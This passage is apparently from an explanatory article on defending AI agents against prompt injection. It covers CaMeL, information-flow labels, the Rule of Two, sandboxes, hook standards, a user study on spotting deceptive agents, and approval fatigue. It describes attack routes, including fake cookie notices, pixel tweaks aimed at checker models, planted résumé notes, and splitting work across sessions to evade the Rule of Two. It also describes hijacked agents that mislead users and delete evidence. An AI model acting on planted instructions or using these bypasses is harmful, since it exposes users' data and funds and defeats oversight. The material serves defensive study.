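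Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for every window that might appear. The planner's programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen as they worked.

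Nearly every plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker could guess that step and put a fake notice in an advertisement. The agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. The team tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first had found. It also built attacks against both checks, rewriting the page to target the code comparison and slightly altering pixels to target the second model.

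It is harder to write rules for an agent that operates a screen than for one that uses a payment tool. A company can forbid payments to unknown accounts, but the coordinates of a click don't show whether it will close a notice or delete a file.

No such design can make every kind of task safe. If the manager tells the agent to "do what this email says", anything a stranger has added to the email also has her authority. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently built systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, fail on much the same few test cases, such as one where the user tells the agent to make a payment using details from a document. It suggests that these failures mark the limit of what tracking information can achieve. That seems right, since the software can establish that the account number came from the document, but the user told the agent to get it there.

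### Labels that follow information

CaMeL's record of where each value came from is an example of information-flow control, which computer scientists developed long before language models. Every value carries labels, and anything computed from several values takes the strictest label of each kind. For trust, this is the same minimum rule that can apply to messages between agents. For secrecy, the label can be a set of permitted readers. If $y$ is computed from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

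$$\text{readers}(y) = \text{readers}(x_1) \cap \dots \cap \text{readers}(x_n)$$

Suppose the assistant writes a reply to the paper supplier, using the supplier's invoice and the department's list of all its suppliers. The department and the paper supplier may read the invoice, but only the department may read the list. The reply may go only to those allowed to read both, so the email tool refuses to send it. The tool does this whether a planted instruction or a mistake led the assistant to use the list.

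The refusal may also be unnecessary. The assistant may have used the list only to find the name of its contact at the paper supplier, which the supplier already knows. The labels show that information from the list could have reached the reply, but not whether anything secret did.

This gets worse over a long task, because one outside email can cause all the agent's later work to be labeled untrusted, a problem known as label creep. FIDES delays label creep by hiding outside values from its planner until they are needed. Trident counts bits instead of labeling the planner's decisions.

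Labeling systems have become less of a burden on users. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that a basic labeling system needed 1.7 times as much human intervention on AgentDojo as FIDES, which completed a similar share of tasks. Prudentia, a newer system whose planner considers the rules when choosing steps, needed even less than FIDES. For example, if the rules bar an agent from emailing anything derived from the supplier list, its planner can look for the contact's name somewhere else.

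Someone still has to decide which sources to trust, and a false record in a trusted database gets a trusted label. The software also checks these labels only when the agent uses a tool. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to tell the manager that an invoice is in order, and she pays it herself, the software can't block the payment.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few companies will rebuild their agents around a special interpreter. In June 2025, Willison offered them a simpler test, which he called the lethal trifecta. An agent is in danger of leaking secrets if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The EchoLeak attack needed all three. Removing any one of them prevents a planted instruction from sending company data to an attacker.

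The trifecta is about data theft, so it doesn't quite fit a payment to the wrong account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers harmful changes. It recommends that an agent do no more than two of the following in one session: process untrustworthy inputs, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and be able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as by a person who approves its actions.

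An assistant that reads strangers' invoices, looks up company records and makes payments has all three. The department can restrict it in three ways:

| What the assistant gives up | What it can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Content from outsiders | Pay regular bills from the company's own records | Read an invoice from a new supplier |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Compare paper prices on the web and request quotes | Check an invoice against an order, or pay it |
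| Payments and messages without approval | Read invoices, compare them with orders and prepare payments | Pay the week's invoices overnight |

Most accounts departments would probably choose the last row. Meta admits that the rule doesn't suit some popular uses, such as background agents, for which asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

An attack can get around the rule by using two sessions, because the rule applies to each session separately. Suppose one session of the assistant reads outside email and writes notes but can't make payments, while another reads the notes and makes payments but never opens an email. Each session seems to satisfy the rule, but the stranger's false account number can pass from the first to the second through the notes. To prevent this, the company has to treat notes based on outside email as untrustworthy input in the session that makes payments.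 The same applies when separate agents handle mail and payments, even if each looks safe on its own.

Meta doesn't present its rule as complete protection. It notes that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that prompt injection can still have less serious effects, such as false statements in an agent's answer.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can run programs and change files without affecting anything else. Companies often combine it with limits on outgoing connections, so that the agent can reach only approved addresses. OpenAI points out that a harness doesn't provide this isolation by itself, so companies have to set it up separately.

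OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. Text in the project tells the agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The company's rules block both actions. The deceived agent may still waste time or propose a bad fix, but it can't put that fix into production.

The Frontier Model Forum describes milder restrictions for agents that browse the web. Some products have a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. Others automatically open a web address only if it is already in a public index, because the index won't contain an address that an attacker has just filled with stolen data.

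Restricting an agent's connections works best when it doesn't need the blocked ones for its job. An accounts department can limit its assistant to the mail server, the supplier database and the payment service, which would keep it from sending data to an attacker's website. The assistant could still email the data to a stranger or pay the wrong account through these approved connections. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved Microsoft service.

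Rules about tool calls are also hard to apply to agents that work through a shell. In *INFUSE* (2026), researchers adapted the approaches of CaMeL and Progent to shell commands and tested each with five models. Neither lowered the attack success rate by a clearly measurable amount, and Progent cut the share of completed tasks by 64% to 75% with three of the four models for which this was recorded. The researchers caution that the result applies to their adaptations, not to every version of the two systems. A likely reason for the result is that one shell command can do almost anything, so it is much harder to write rules for than a payment tool.

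### Checking rules while the agent runs

A company may run agents on frameworks from different suppliers, each with its own way to block a call. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which joined the foundation's work on generative AI in September 2026, is an attempt to make such controls portable. It defines hooks, fixed points in the agent's loop where the platform lets other software inspect what is happening and apply the company's policy.

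In the accounts department, a hook before each tool call could pass the proposed payment to a separate program, which would allow it, block it or send it to the manager. The department could write one policy for both the assistant and the payment agent, even if they ran on different frameworks. The standard also calls for agents that people can inspect and trace, with a record of what they did and why. This would help an investigator trace a false account number back to an old email.

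The standard began outside OWASP. According to Business Wire, staff of the security company Zenity coordinated it, and it is free to use and open to other contributors. Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials and a similar purpose. Microsoft argues that existing policy engines give reliable yes-or-no answers but don't define when to step in during an agent's work or what information to collect. Having two competing specifications could bring back some of the fragmentation that both were meant to remove.

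A rule attached to a hook can use only the information the platform passes to it. If the platform passes a payment's amount and account number but not where they came from, the rule can't treat an account number from an email differently from one in the supplier records.

### Whether people notice that an agent misleads them

Nearly all these designs ask a person to decide when the rules don't settle a case. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice when an agent is misleading them. The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI every day or frequently, and gave each of them three of nine realistic tasks to complete with an agent's help. They set up every task so that the agent would mislead its user. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email made it leak information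 and delete the evidence. In a third, a tampered tool description led it to inflate a rival travel company's price.

Participants saw one of three warnings. Afterwards the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as well as "yes".

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder with every answer | 20.0% |
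| An alert that interrupted the user after suspicious output | 25.0% |

Far fewer could say what had happened. With the opening notice, 2.7% correctly described the attack.

The abstract says 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, but that is the result for the weakest warning only, and the overall figure was 14.1%. Even that is probably a share of tasks rather than people, since another table lists 85 participants, or 28%, who perceived an attack. The text also describes three groups of about 100, while the tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The difference between the reminder and the alert is therefore too small to rely on, as are the differences of a few percentage points behind the claim that technical experts do worse than others. But on any reading of the data, most people missed most of the deceptions.

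The alert helped most when users could easily check the result. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the travel booking and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Many of the people who noticed nothing trusted the agent more afterwards because the warnings made it seem well monitored.

The study measured whether people noticed a deception, which differs from deciding whether to approve a payment. Someone asked to approve a payment at least knows there is a decision to make. But the alert appeared when the output was suspicious, so in real use it would depend on software detecting a problem first.

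### Approval that people can use

The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue from approval requests as one of its limitations. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals users click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

The *Trident* results give an idea of how rarely an approver would see a real attack. The system asked for approval about once per ReplanInject run, and the request showed the attacker's action in 6.7% of attacked runs. In the test, someone attacked every one of these runs. Suppose that in an accounts department an attacker targets one task in 1,000, and that ordinary tasks also produce about one request each. The manager would then see one malicious request in roughly

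$$\frac{1}{0.001 \times 0.067} \approx 15{,}000$$

It would be surprising if she read that one carefully.

User approvals can weaken a system. FIDES let almost no attacks through on its own, but when a user could override its rules and approved every request, 6.5% of the ReplanInject attacks succeeded with GPT-4.1. It also completed about seven times as many tasks. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Real users fall somewhere between these extremes. *Trident* estimates that if a user wrongly approved one in ten of the malicious requests, at most 0.6% of the attacks on its own system would succeed.

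Asking for approval less often is the obvious improvement. Trident doesn't ask about a call if everything in it came from trusted sources, and it refuses some calls without asking, such as a payment to an account that isn't on file. Depending on the model, Trident completed 48.1% to 59.2% of attacked tasks with no more than one approval each, compared with 54.2% to 74.2% with no limit on approvals. A department could accept the lower completion rate and have the assistant hand the remaining tasks back to a person.

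The approval request itself should contain the information the person needs to decide. The confirmation window in the WhatsApp demonstration did not. Trident shows the exact call, marks which parts came from outside, and makes the full content available. Each approval covers only that call.

The manager can't tell from any of this whether the paper supplier has really changed banks. She would need a request that includes the old and new account numbers, a note that the new one came from an email, and the supplier's phone number from the company's own records. Calling the supplier takes a few minutes, which is reasonable for a change of bank account but not for every invoice.
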